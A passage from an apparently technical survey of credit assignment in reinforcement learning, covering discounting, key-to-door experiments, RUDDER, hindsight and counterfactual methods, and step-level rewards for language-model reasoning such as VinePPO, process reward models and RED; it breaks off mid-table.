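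The effect of a small λ depends on how accurate the critic is. If the critic is accurate, the first TD error contains the key's full advantage and the later ones average zero, so reducing their weight removes only noise. But if the critic's value estimates don't reflect the key until the learner reaches the door 100 moves later, the TD error of +5 occurs there. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, that error adds only 0.01 points to the estimated advantage of picking up the key. With λ at 1 it adds 1.8, but the estimate also includes much more of the noise from the apples.

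In experiments with simulated robots, intermediate values of γ and λ usually worked best. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. One-step estimates were too biased and performed poorly. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so at these settings the weight on later TD errors falls to about a third within 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. That short span suits walking, where a bad movement soon unbalances the robot, but it isn't evidence that the same settings suit a task with a 30-second delay.

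The best values of λ were lower than the best values of γ. The researchers think this is likely because λ introduces bias only when the critic is wrong, while discounting an undiscounted task introduces bias even when the critic is perfect.

### Two reasons to discount

A discount can be part of the goal. If every move carries a 1% chance that the game will end, the learner has about a 1.1% chance of lasting another 450 moves, and discounting by 0.99 per move correctly accounts for this. The 10 points behind the door are then worth 0.11 points when the learner sees the key. If picking up the key would mean missing one apple, the learner should leave the key.

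A discount can also be used to reduce noise, as Schulman and colleagues do. They want to maximise the undiscounted total reward, and they treat γ as a setting of the algorithm. A learner that left the key to get one more apple would then be making a mistake caused by that setting. The update formula is the same whether γ is part of the goal or only reduces noise, so the developer has to decide which total the learner should maximise before judging its behaviour.

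In key-to-door, discounting reduces the noise but makes the key's effect harder to detect. Suppose the apple noise is spread evenly over the 450 moves and the learner chooses whether to take the key just before those moves begin. A discount of 0.99 reduces the standard deviation of the return from 25 to about 8, but it also reduces the door's contribution from 10 to 0.11. Detecting the key's effect would then take about 90,000 episodes per choice instead of 100. Even a discount of 0.998 would raise the number to about 280.

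Hung and colleagues trace the problem ultimately to discounting. But in their tests, learners without a discount also failed when the apple rewards varied too much, because removing the discount keeps all the noise as well as the full signal. In their main key-to-door test, the only learner that reliably picked up the key had an added mechanism for sending value directly to remembered moments. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports that an ordinary learner failed similarly in a version where the door was worth 5 points.

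### When closeness in time is a poor guide

Crediting recent actions is reasonable when actions take effect quickly. Rheza Budiono's blog post *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (2022) gives the example of Space Invaders, a game of fast reactions, and contrasts it with studying for a Friday quiz. An enjoyable dinner on Thursday, between the studying and the quiz, adds noise to the credit for studying.

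Key-to-door has the same structure. With γ at 0.99, λ at 0.95 and a delay of 100 moves, a TD error at the door gives the move just before it more than 400 times as much weight as the move that picked up the key. Moves among the apples also get credit, which averages out over many episodes, but the move that picked up the key, which deserves credit, still gets very little.

In *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, Daley, Machado and White (2024) found that value estimates could move further and further from the truth when each value changed only in response to the TD error one step later. This is a simple version of giving the most weight to TD errors with a known delay, which a developer might try after learning that the reward comes about 450 moves after the key.

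Their example has two inputs and no rewards, so both true values are zero. At each step the learner stays at the same input with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the critic's values are +1 and −1. The expected TD error at the first input is 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.6) − 1 = −1.18, which correctly lowers its value. At the second input it is +1.18. If the algorithm waits one step, the learner has usually switched, so the first input gets an average correction of 0.9 × [0.4 × (−1.18) + 0.6 × 1.18] = +0.21. With a step size of 1, its value rises from 1 to 1.21, and the error keeps growing.

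Daley and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the weights on TD errors never increase with delay, at least when the learner stores a separate value for each input and evaluates the policy it is following. A recency rule can therefore reach the correct values in key-to-door if the input shows whether the learner has the key, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in a practical number of episodes.

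Pignatelli and colleagues identify three features of a task that make credit hard to assign, and key-to-door has all of them:

- **Delayed effects.** Many moves separate the key from the door, and the number of possible links between actions and outcomes grows with the delay.
- **Actions with little influence.** None of the 450 moves among the apples changes whether the door will open. In other tasks, chance may outweigh the actions, or only a rare sequence of actions may succeed.
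- **Many paths to the same outcome.** The learner can reach the key by many routes, so no single turn is essential. Once it finds one that works, it may stop trying the others, and its estimates of their values stay poor, which makes the advantages inaccurate too.

One way to shorten the delay is to treat a whole sub-task, such as fetching the key, as a single action. The learner then makes only a few decisions between the start of the game and the door. But a designer or another algorithm has to identify useful sub-tasks first.

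The learner must also reach the reward at least once before any of these methods can pass it back. In key-to-door, that means picking up the key by chance and later opening the door. If this never happens, the problem is exploration, and a better credit rule won't solve it. If it happens occasionally and the learner still doesn't improve, credit assignment is the more likely cause. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, it is still an open question how many successes a method needs before it starts to learn.

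## Can credit reach an early action without passing through every step between?

In the key-to-door game, step-by-step methods need a critic that keeps track of the key through 450 moves among the apples. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers developed several ways to link the door's reward directly to the move that picked up the key. Some move the reward to an earlier step, some work backwards from the outcome to the action that probably led to it, and some use later events to separate an action's effect from luck.

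In this section, an action is one move. Suppose the learner picks up the key, earns only 160 points from apples because few appear, and then opens the door for 10 more. Without discounting, its return is 170. The value before the choice was 185, so a Monte Carlo update assigns −15 to picking up the key, although the true advantage of that action is +5. Each method below has to bring this estimate closer to +5.

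### Moving the reward to an earlier step

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network to predict an episode's total return from the sequence of inputs and actions. They used an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and can store information as it goes. The trained network predicts the final return after every move, and each move receives the change in the prediction as its new reward:

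new reward(t) = g(t) − g(t−1)

Here g(t) is the return predicted from everything up to step t, and the prediction before the first step is set to zero. A final correction accounts for any difference between the last prediction and the actual return.

If the network predicts 185 before the learner reaches the key and 190 afterwards, picking up the key earns +5 immediately. The shortage of apples then lowers the prediction by 20, and opening the door adds nothing because the prediction already included it. The new rewards add up to 185 + 5 − 20 + 0 = 170, the same as the original return.

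If RUDDER's new rewards add up to the original return in every episode, and later rewards count in full, every policy has the same expected return as before. The optimal policies therefore stay optimal, even if RUDDER's predictions are poor. With a discount below 1 this guarantee no longer holds, because giving a reward 450 moves earlier changes how much it counts. In potential-based shaping, which also preserves the optimal policies, the designer has to supply the potentials, whereas RUDDER learns its predictions from finished episodes.

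Moving the reward reduces the noise when the learner uses only the immediate reward. If it added up all the new rewards from the key onwards, it would get 5 − 20 = −15 again. Ignoring the later rewards is safe if they average zero, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that they do when the expected new reward at each step equals the change in action value, Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁). The learner can then estimate an action's advantage by averaging its immediate rewards.

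The network's prediction therefore has to change when an important action happens. If it rises only when the door opens, the reward stays at the door and the delay remains. If it fluctuates for no reason, irrelevant moves receive rewards. When the last input shows everything that matters, such as a key in the learner's hand, the network can predict the return from that input alone, without detecting when the key was picked up. To prevent this, the researchers gave the network the differences between consecutive steps as its input.

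RUDDER was tested on three small tasks designed to expose weaknesses in other methods. In one, moving up and then right lost 50 points immediately but earned 150 at the end of the episode, while any other opening earned 50 points immediately and nothing later. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned the better opening significantly faster than two methods with eligibility traces and three forms of reward shaping, and its lead grew as the delay lengthened.

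The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. The researchers compared PPO, a standard policy gradient method, with and without RUDDER. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and had higher final scores in 29. With three runs per game, 29 out of 52 is not clearly better than an even split. The gains were larger in four games that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling. They also warned that RUDDER might not help when rewards come quickly, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

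Later methods simplified the prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that trains a network to give each step a reward so that the sum matches the return, by minimising

(return − sum of the predicted step rewards)².

Another method, Randomized Return Decomposition, fits the return using a random sample of steps, which takes less computation but makes the estimates less accurate. A third method gives every step an equal share of the return, much like the rule that Minsky criticised. Equal shares can still work over many episodes, because an action that often occurs in successful episodes ends up with a higher average, but a single episode isn't enough to tell which step mattered.

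### Sending value through memory

Hung and colleagues solved their original key-to-door game with Temporal Value Transport, or TVT. The learner stores a compressed record of every moment in a memory that it can search. When it reaches the door, its critic has to predict whether the door will open, so the network learns to look up the moment when it picked up the key. TVT uses this lookup as a link between the two moments. If the lookup is strong enough, the algorithm adds a reward at each remembered moment t:

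r(t) ← r(t) + α · w(t) · V

V is the critic's prediction just after the lookup, w(t) is the share of attention on that memory, and α is a discount for the jump. Suppose the critic predicts 10 points at the door, half the attention is on the memory of the pickup, and α is 0.9. TVT then adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 points to the reward at the pickup, however many moves separate the pickup from the door. It doesn't add rewards to very recent moments, because ordinary discounted learning already gives them credit.

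The variance of the return estimate at the start of the episode was nearly a hundred times smaller with TVT than with the undiscounted return. TVT also worked across two gaps in a longer game. The learner needed a key to open a door with a coloured square behind it. After another round of apples, it had to choose the square of the same colour. When the learner recalled the colour, TVT sent value back to opening the door, and when it recalled the key, TVT sent part of that value back to picking up the key. Without TVT, the same learner never learned to fetch the key for this purpose.

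TVT also taught learners to look for information. In one task, the learner could discover the hidden values of three objects by touching them, then earn points from the good ones 30 seconds later. It usually touched all three with TVT and about one without it.

Hung and colleagues call TVT partly heuristic. Unlike RUDDER, it can change an episode's total reward, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. It also rewards moments that help the critic predict, whether or not the learner's actions at those moments affected the later reward. A learner that happened to pass a useful sign could get credit for whatever it was doing at the time. On tasks that didn't need long-distance credit, the learner generally did as well with TVT as without it, but slightly worse on one.

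*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* replaces the memory lookup with a regression. It trains a network to explain each reward using the current state and all earlier states in the episode:

r(t) ≈ gate(sₜ) · [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)] + b(sₜ)

The term b is the part of the reward that the current state explains, and c is the contribution of each earlier state. The gate, between 0 and 1, sets how much the earlier states count toward the current reward. Once the network has learned c, the learner receives c(s) as an extra reward, called a synthetic return, as soon as it reaches state s. In key-to-door, c rose sharply when the learner picked up the key and stayed near zero among the apples.

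Synthetic returns can divide one reward among several causes, which TVT can't. In a version of the game Catch, the learner tried to catch 20 balls and received its whole score at the end. With synthetic returns it learned to catch all 20, while the same learner without them averaged 13. In the Atari game Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, the best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning system to reach that level, needed 43.5 billion in its best run. But results with synthetic returns varied greatly between runs and depended on the settings.

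The regression can also credit the wrong state. If the learner always passes a lamp just before picking up the key, crediting the lamp fits the data as well as crediting the key. The gate also assumes that an earlier state contributes to only one later moment, so the method may do poorly when an action has many separate effects.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Synthetic returns give credit to states, and the learner still has to find the actions that lead to them. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compared the probability of an action before and after the outcome is known. If the policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and h(a|s,s′) is the probability that it took a given that it later reached s′, then the credit from a later reward r at s′ is

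(h(a|s,s′)/π(a|s) − 1) · r.

Suppose a policy takes action A half the time and action B otherwise. A leads to a reward of 1 in 90% of episodes and B in 10%. Among the rewarded episodes, 90% began with A and 10% with B. A's coefficient is therefore 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8, and B's is 0.1/0.5 − 1 = −0.8. An action that is taken half the time and doesn't affect the reward also appears in half of the rewarded episodes, so its coefficient is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0 and it gets no credit, however large the reward.

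Half of all episodes earn the reward, so A's average credit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which equals its advantage, 0.9 − 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the ratio h/π is also how many times more likely the outcome is after action A than under the policy as a whole. One rewarded episode therefore provides an update for every action, including those the learner didn't take.

A second form uses the episode's return instead of a later state, with the coefficient 1 − π/h. This form produced the delivery robot's hindsight advantage of 0.33. For action A, the coefficient is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44. It differs from the first form's coefficient because this form averages only over episodes in which the learner took A. Ninety percent of those episodes earn the reward, so the average is 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.4, as before.

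The learner has to estimate h, which it can do by training a classifier to guess the earlier action from the starting state and the outcome. This is ordinary supervised learning, and there are usually far fewer possible actions than possible states.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both forms with standard policy gradient methods on small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each. In one task, the first action determined whether the episode ended with +1 or −1, but the inputs in between looked the same and came with random rewards. Bootstrapping failed because the critic couldn't distinguish the situations, and Monte Carlo learning got worse as the noise increased. The state form performed best under the noise. The return form did about as well as Monte Carlo learning, because the return included all the noise. In another task, the researchers hid the state that distinguished the two actions'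 results, and of the two forms, only the return form still helped.

An inaccurate classifier can badly distort credit because the method divides by a probability. If an irrelevant action has a probability of 0.01 and the classifier estimates 0.03 in hindsight, its coefficient is +2 instead of 0. In the return form, estimating 0.01 for an action whose true probability is 0.5 gives a coefficient of −49. The classifier must also be updated as the policy changes, since h changes with it. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open problem, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) still addresses how to estimate the ratio reliably.

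### Taking luck out of the baseline

An ordinary baseline includes only what the learner knew before choosing. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a baseline can also include information about the future, on one condition: once the input is known, the information must reveal nothing about which action the learner took. The update is then

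θ ← θ + α · [G(t) − V(sₜ,Φₜ)] · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where Φ is a summary of what happened in the episode.

"Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a girl who plays football badly with strangers and wins because one teammate is excellent. She couldn't have known the teammate's skill beforehand, but her own play didn't cause it, so it can be included afterwards in the baseline, the expected return that is subtracted from the actual return. The baseline is then close to the value of a win, and her mistakes get little credit for the result.

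In key-to-door, Φ could be the number of points available from apples. With 160 points from apples and a 50% chance that the learner took the key, the expected return is 160 + 5 = 165. If the learner took the key and its return was 170, the advantage of taking it is +5, which is correct. If it left the key and earned 160, the advantage of leaving it is −5. The baseline removes all the noise from the apples.

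The proof for ordinary baselines still works, because knowing Φ doesn't change the probabilities of the policy's actions. Mesnard and colleagues also proved that the variance of the advantage estimate is no higher than with V(s) alone.

If Φ also showed whether the door had opened, it would reveal that the learner had the key. The baseline would then be 170, so the advantage would be zero and the learner would get no credit for a good choice. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, because the learner treats every outcome as luck.

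One network learns to produce Φ, a summary of the whole episode that helps predict the return. A second network predicts the action from Φ. Training penalises the first network whenever Φ makes the action easier to predict than the policy's own probabilities do. The method fails when the second network misses information that the baseline is using. In a one-step task with a lot of random noise, the method did far better than an ordinary policy gradient. With very little noise it did worse, because Φ still contained traces of the action and the learner attributed results it had caused to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

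The researchers then made a version of key-to-door in which the ten apples were worth either 1 or 10 points each, depending on the episode, while the door was worth only 1. A standard learner with a critic needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The new method learned quickly and consistently, and did better than both forms of hindsight credit assignment. When every apple was worth 1 point, the standard learner and the new method both solved the game. The two hindsight methods struggled even to collect the apples.

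In another test, the learner worked on up to six tasks mixed together in one episode, and the reward for each choice arrived in a later room. The new method solved all the tasks in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the standard learner had not solved the tasks with small rewards, and the hindsight methods had learned almost nothing about them.

### When the later state reveals the action

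Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, explained why hindsight credit assignment had struggled. A later state often contains traces of earlier actions that have nothing to do with the reward. In key-to-door, if the input always shows whether the learner has the key, every apple it collects with the key in hand seems to depend on having picked up the key. Their method, COCOA, asks only how the action affected the chance of the rewarding event:

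w(s,a,u) = P(a | s, the rewarding event u)/π(a|s) − 1

If the learner takes the key half the time, the coefficients for taking it are:

| Later reward | Using the full state | Using only the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, with the key in hand | +1 | 0 |
| Apple, without the key | −1 | 0 |
| Door | +1 | +1 |

In the episode with 160 points from apples, the full-state method credits taking the key with 160 + 10 = 170 points. In a typical episode without the key, it gives −180. These errors cancel over many episodes, leaving the correct average of +5, but a single episode gives almost no information about the key. COCOA's credit is 10 when the door opens and 0 when it doesn't, which also averages +5 but with far less noise.

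Meulemans and colleagues proved that if every sequence of actions leads deterministically to a different state, the full-state method becomes identical to REINFORCE without a baseline. Many environments come close to this, including games that the learner sees as images, because almost any action changes some detail of what follows. For a simplified task with one decision and one final reward, they also proved that the variance is lowest when the outcome contains no information beyond the reward. The outcome must still fully predict the reward, or the update can be biased.

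Experiments with COCOA used a simplified key-to-door task with 100 steps between the key and the door. The first comparison supplied exact coefficients and values, so that errors in the learned models couldn't affect the results. COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a learner with perfect action values, while both hindsight methods did barely better than REINFORCE. When every method had to learn its own model, COCOA still needed fewer episodes than the others, which included an ordinary value baseline, a learned action-value critic and TrajCV, a more recent method for reducing variance. As the distance between the key and the door grew, COCOA's signal stayed strong while the other methods' signals weakened.

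In the test with exact models, Meulemans and colleagues also found that the return form of hindsight credit assignment was biased even with the correct hindsight probabilities. The proof for this form assumes that every action could have led to the observed return, which is false whenever only one action could have produced it.

COCOA still has to learn a classifier that predicts the action from the reward, and errors in that classifier bias the update. The classifier is trained only on rewarding events under the current policy, so it has little data when rewards are rare. It also cannot distinguish between different events with the same reward. When the researchers gave the treasure behind the door the same value as one kind of apple, the basic version of COCOA did noticeably worse. A second version, which describes each event with learned features as well as its value, was unaffected.

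COCOA measures how an action changes the chance of a reward, averaged over everything that might happen. The future-aware baseline of Mesnard and colleagues instead estimates what a different action would have earned in a particular episode, with the same luck. Meulemans and colleagues suggest combining the two, but this would require inferring which events the learner couldn't control.

### What later researchers kept

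Recent papers keep the direct link but replace the parts that were hard to learn. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) criticizes COCOA and the future-aware baseline for needing a learned model to answer their counterfactual questions. Its own test for small, tabular tasks uses running counts of how often events occur, which makes the test exact and easy to check but less general. The paper also abandons the gradual redistribution of RUDDER and its successors, so only bookmarked steps can receive credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) instead spreads credit over every step, using Shapley values and an explicit causal model.

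Language model researchers have adapted the same ideas, often replacing the trained classifier with a language model. Zhang describes one method that reviews a finished attempt to judge which turns mattered, and another that estimates what the result would have been if a default action had replaced one turn. Both depend on the language model's judgement, and an attempt's success doesn't show whether a particular turn caused it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead removes one of two cooperating models and measures how the shared reward changes. The comparison run doesn't depend on what the removed model wrote, so its reward is a valid baseline for the same reason that the points from apples are.

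The original algorithms are less common in language-model training. GRPO in its usual form doesn't use redistribution, hindsight probabilities or a future-aware baseline. The evidence for the hindsight and counterfactual methods comes mainly from small games built to test credit assignment. It shows that a learner can credit an early action without passing value through every step, if it can learn a good enough model of what the action changed.

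## How is one reward divided within a single chain of reasoning?

A language model that reasons at length may write thousands of tokens before a program marks its answer right or wrong. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage, its mark minus the group's average. A comma gets the same credit as a token that sets up the right equation or one that introduces a mistake. The alternatives below divide the reward among individual tokens or steps, where a step is usually one line of reasoning.

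### A solution that recovers from a mistake

Suppose a problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. The model solves this problem half the time. In one response it makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer, 14. Suppose also that we know the model's chance of success after each step:

| Step | What the model writes | Chance of success afterwards | Equal credit | Change in the chance |
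|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 | | |
| 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 5x = 6x − 7 (it should be 6x − 14) | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | x = 7 | 0.2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7/14 is not 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value at any point is the chance of success. Each step only adds text to the input, so a step's advantage is exactly how much it changes that chance. Stating 14 as the final answer raises the chance from 0.9 to 1, which brings the total change from all the steps to 0.5. Equal credit gives the whole 0.5 to every step, including the mistake.

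### Why equal credit works at all

Training with equal credit still teaches the model to avoid the mistake. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time after making the mistake and 80% of the time after multiplying out correctly. On average, the mistake's credit is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the correct line's is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. The mistake loses credit in four responses for every one in which the model recovers and the mistake gains credit. The credit for tokens that make no difference cancels out on average, as it does for the delivery robot's choice of door.

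Equal credit makes the learning signal noisy. If the response had ended at x = 7, the first step would have received −0.5 even though it was sound. A mistake that lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points stands out from this noise after a few responses, but detecting a choice that changes the rate by one point takes tens of thousands. Zhang considers equal credit workable for single responses of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens because only a few tokens are critical decisions. The variance of the whole update still grows in proportion to the number of actions that share the reward.

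### Restarting from intermediate points

PPO's critic is supposed to solve this problem. *VinePPO* (2025) tested such critics on mathematical reasoning and found that their predictions were often poor. They were barely better than random guessing at comparing alternative next steps. This may explain why GRPO loses so little by having no critic.

VinePPO, the paper's own method, replaces the critic with sampling. A language model can restart from any point in a response given the text so far, so VinePPO generates several continuations from each intermediate point. The fraction that reach the right answer is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it, as in the last column of the table.

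Zhang's survey gives a different formula, the final reward minus the value at the current token. In the example, that would give the four steps +0.5, +0.4, +0.8 and +0.8, so the mistake would get positive credit. Both formulas are right on average, but the survey's credit for a step includes all the luck that comes after it, which VinePPO's difference removes.

The estimates are noisy when there are few continuations. With eight from each point, the standard error of step 1's credit is about 0.25, more than twice the credit itself. Reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 200 continuations from each point. The errors average out over many responses, but even eight continuations per point require generating a lot of text. They contain as much text as 20 full responses for a solution of four equal steps, and about 200 for one of fifty.

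VinePPO nevertheless did better than PPO and the other methods tested on two standard benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). It needed as little as a third of the total running time, so better credit assignment saved more time than generating the extra text took. For a given accuracy on the training problems, it was also more accurate on new ones. The time spent on extra text will be harder to recover when responses run to tens of thousands of tokens, because each restart can be very long.

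Sampled responses can share a beginning, as they do in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026). According to Zhang's summary, the method branches where the model could have taken a different path, then passes the results at the ends of the branches back to each fork.

### Process reward models

A **process reward model** scores every step of a solution. Once trained, it can do this in a single pass, without generating continuations. An outcome reward model learns only from whether whole solutions reached the right answer.

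In the first full comparison, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They counted wrong final answers, and asked people to check the reasoning behind the right ones. In each row below, a reward model chose the final answer from 96 attempts:

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
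|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone left many more reasoning errors in solutions that reached the right answer. However, the last two rows are almost the same, so step labels added nothing measurable once the model had learned from human-written solutions. One reason may be that the outcome reward models' predictions agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels used to train them. The reward models had apparently learned some of the credit assignment without step labels, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

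The figures for faulty reasoning are also uncertain. The 12.4% is an average of two counts, 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough. By the stricter count, the second row is slightly worse than the first, at 2.6%.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, most of which were convincing but had wrong answers. A process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly from 100 solutions per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

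The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical solutions, using labels from the large process reward model instead of humans. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. They attribute this to credit assignment, because when a label shows only that a solution failed, the reward model has to infer where the mistake is. They explain the near tie in the earlier study by its small number of step labels. But they didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that step labels help to select good solutions and are weaker evidence that step rewards help to train a policy.

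Judging whether a step is correct also differs from judging how much credit it deserves. The labellers in this study stopped at the first mistake, and Uesato and colleagues marked every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Step 4 of the fraction problem rescued the solution, but it would get no label under the first method and a bad one under the second. This matters little for choosing between short solutions, but such labels are a poor basis for training a model to check and correct its own work.

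### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step of a solution automatically. Another model writes eight continuations from each step. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

They trained on the hard labels, which are very generous. A step is labelled good if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, so a mistake that leaves a 20% chance of success is still labelled good with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Zhang's survey describes the test as requiring a "sufficient fraction" of correct continuations, which makes it sound stricter than it was. The hard label measures whether the solution can still be saved, and for step 2 of the example it usually can.

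The step scores still helped in reinforcement learning. These are accuracies after PPO training, with the reward coming either once from an outcome reward model or after every step:

| Model and problems | Before | Outcome reward model | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
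| Mistral 7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step scores added between 0.8 and 2.4 percentage points. But the comparison is between two learned reward models, so it doesn't show that step scores improve on an exact check of the final answer, which is the reward in most reasoning training today.

### Progress or a promising position

A process reward model trained on soft labels would predict the chance of success after each step, here 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. A developer who used these predictions directly as rewards would reward the model for being in a promising position. After step 4, the model could restate its result ten times and receive another 0.9 each time, because its chance of success would stay at 0.9. A step that lowered the chance from 0.9 to 0.8 would also receive more reward than one that raised it from 0.3 to 0.6.

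Setlur and colleagues argued in 2024 that the reward for a step should instead be the change it makes in the chance of success, which they call progress. Step 4 then earns +0.7 once, and restating the result earns nothing. This also distinguishes the mistake in step 2 from the harmless step 3, because the chance of success is the same after both steps but only step 2 lowered it.

They also argued that the chance of success should be measured using a second model, called the prover, which continues the solution from each point. If the policy itself is used instead, progress equals the policy's own advantage. The outcome reward already supplies that on average, so adding progress only makes the expected update larger. A different prover can add new information, provided that its chance of success depends on the step. Progress would be zero at every step for a prover that always solved the problem,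 and also for one that always failed.

### Counting the worst step

PURE, a method from 2025, keeps the step scores but changes how they add up. As Zhang describes it, the usual approach values a step by the expected sum of the rewards from there on, which a model can inflate with safe steps that contribute nothing. PURE uses the lowest of those rewards. With the same four numbers as step scores:

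| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum from this step on | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest from this step on | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Adding ten restatements scored 0.9 each would raise the sum at step 1 from 1.9 to 10.9 but leave the lowest score at 0.2. Wang and colleagues had already used the lowest step score to rank finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the step scores, which penalizes long solutions because fifty steps scored 0.98 each have a product of only 0.36.

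Zhang reports that taking the lowest score reduced exploitation of the reward model during training. The rule suits a proof, in which one false step ruins everything after it, better than it suits a model that corrects its own mistakes. Step 4 keeps its 0.9, but step 1 gets 0.2 however well the model recovers, and a second mistake of the same size adds no further penalty. A model could also avoid low scores by saying little that a reward model could mark down, so taking the lowest score removes the incentive to pad but not every way to game the scores.

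### Dividing a reward model's score

Many requests have no single correct answer, so the reward is a reward model's score for the whole response. An anonymous paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, divides that score with a method called RED. It runs the reward model on every beginning of the response, and sets

reward for a token = score with the token − score without it.

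RUDDER takes the same kind of difference, but has to train a network to make the predictions. In the RED paper's illustration, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The full answer scores 0.8, and the opening "Yes" gets 0.40 of this. Zhang's survey says that RED trains a small additional model on the reward model's internal states, but the RED paper uses only the scores that the reward model already produces.

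The token rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so without discounting it works like a baseline, and subtracting it does not change which policy is best. The method's weak point is its scores for partial responses, which may mean little because reward models learn from comparisons of finished responses.

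Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use attention to divide the reward model's final score among the tokens. The model's last layer gives each token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the calculation, and each token receives a share of the score in proportion to that weight. This takes almost no extra computation, and Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training.

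Chan and colleagues also claim that the method can't change which policies are optimal, because it is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state, which here is the text so far. That text determines the final score and the attention weights only if the model always completes it the same way, but during reinforcement learning the model samples its tokens. Chan and colleagues mention that one could average over the possible completions, but their formula uses the score and weights of the response the model actually wrote.

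Attention-based rewards can steer training towards a worse response. Suppose a response can end with either of two words. The first gives a final score of 1.0, with 10% of the attention on that word, and the second gives 0.6, with 50% of the attention on it. The attention-based reward is then 0.1 for the first word and 0.3 for the second. A policy gradient method credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, so it would favour the second word, which gives the worse response. The total rewards are still 1.0 and 0.6, so the best policy hasn't changed, but training may move away from it. Mixing in the original reward at the end, as Chan and colleagues allow, reduces this risk. With equal shares of both, the first word earns 0.55 and the second 0.45. RED avoids the problem because the score of a partial response doesn't depend on what comes later.

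The paper on RED compared both methods with ordinary PPO. The last two columns give GPT-4's verdicts when it compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning:

| Base model | Method | Reward model's score | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO with attention weights | −0.43 | 28.5% | 31.5% |
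| LLaMA 7B | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
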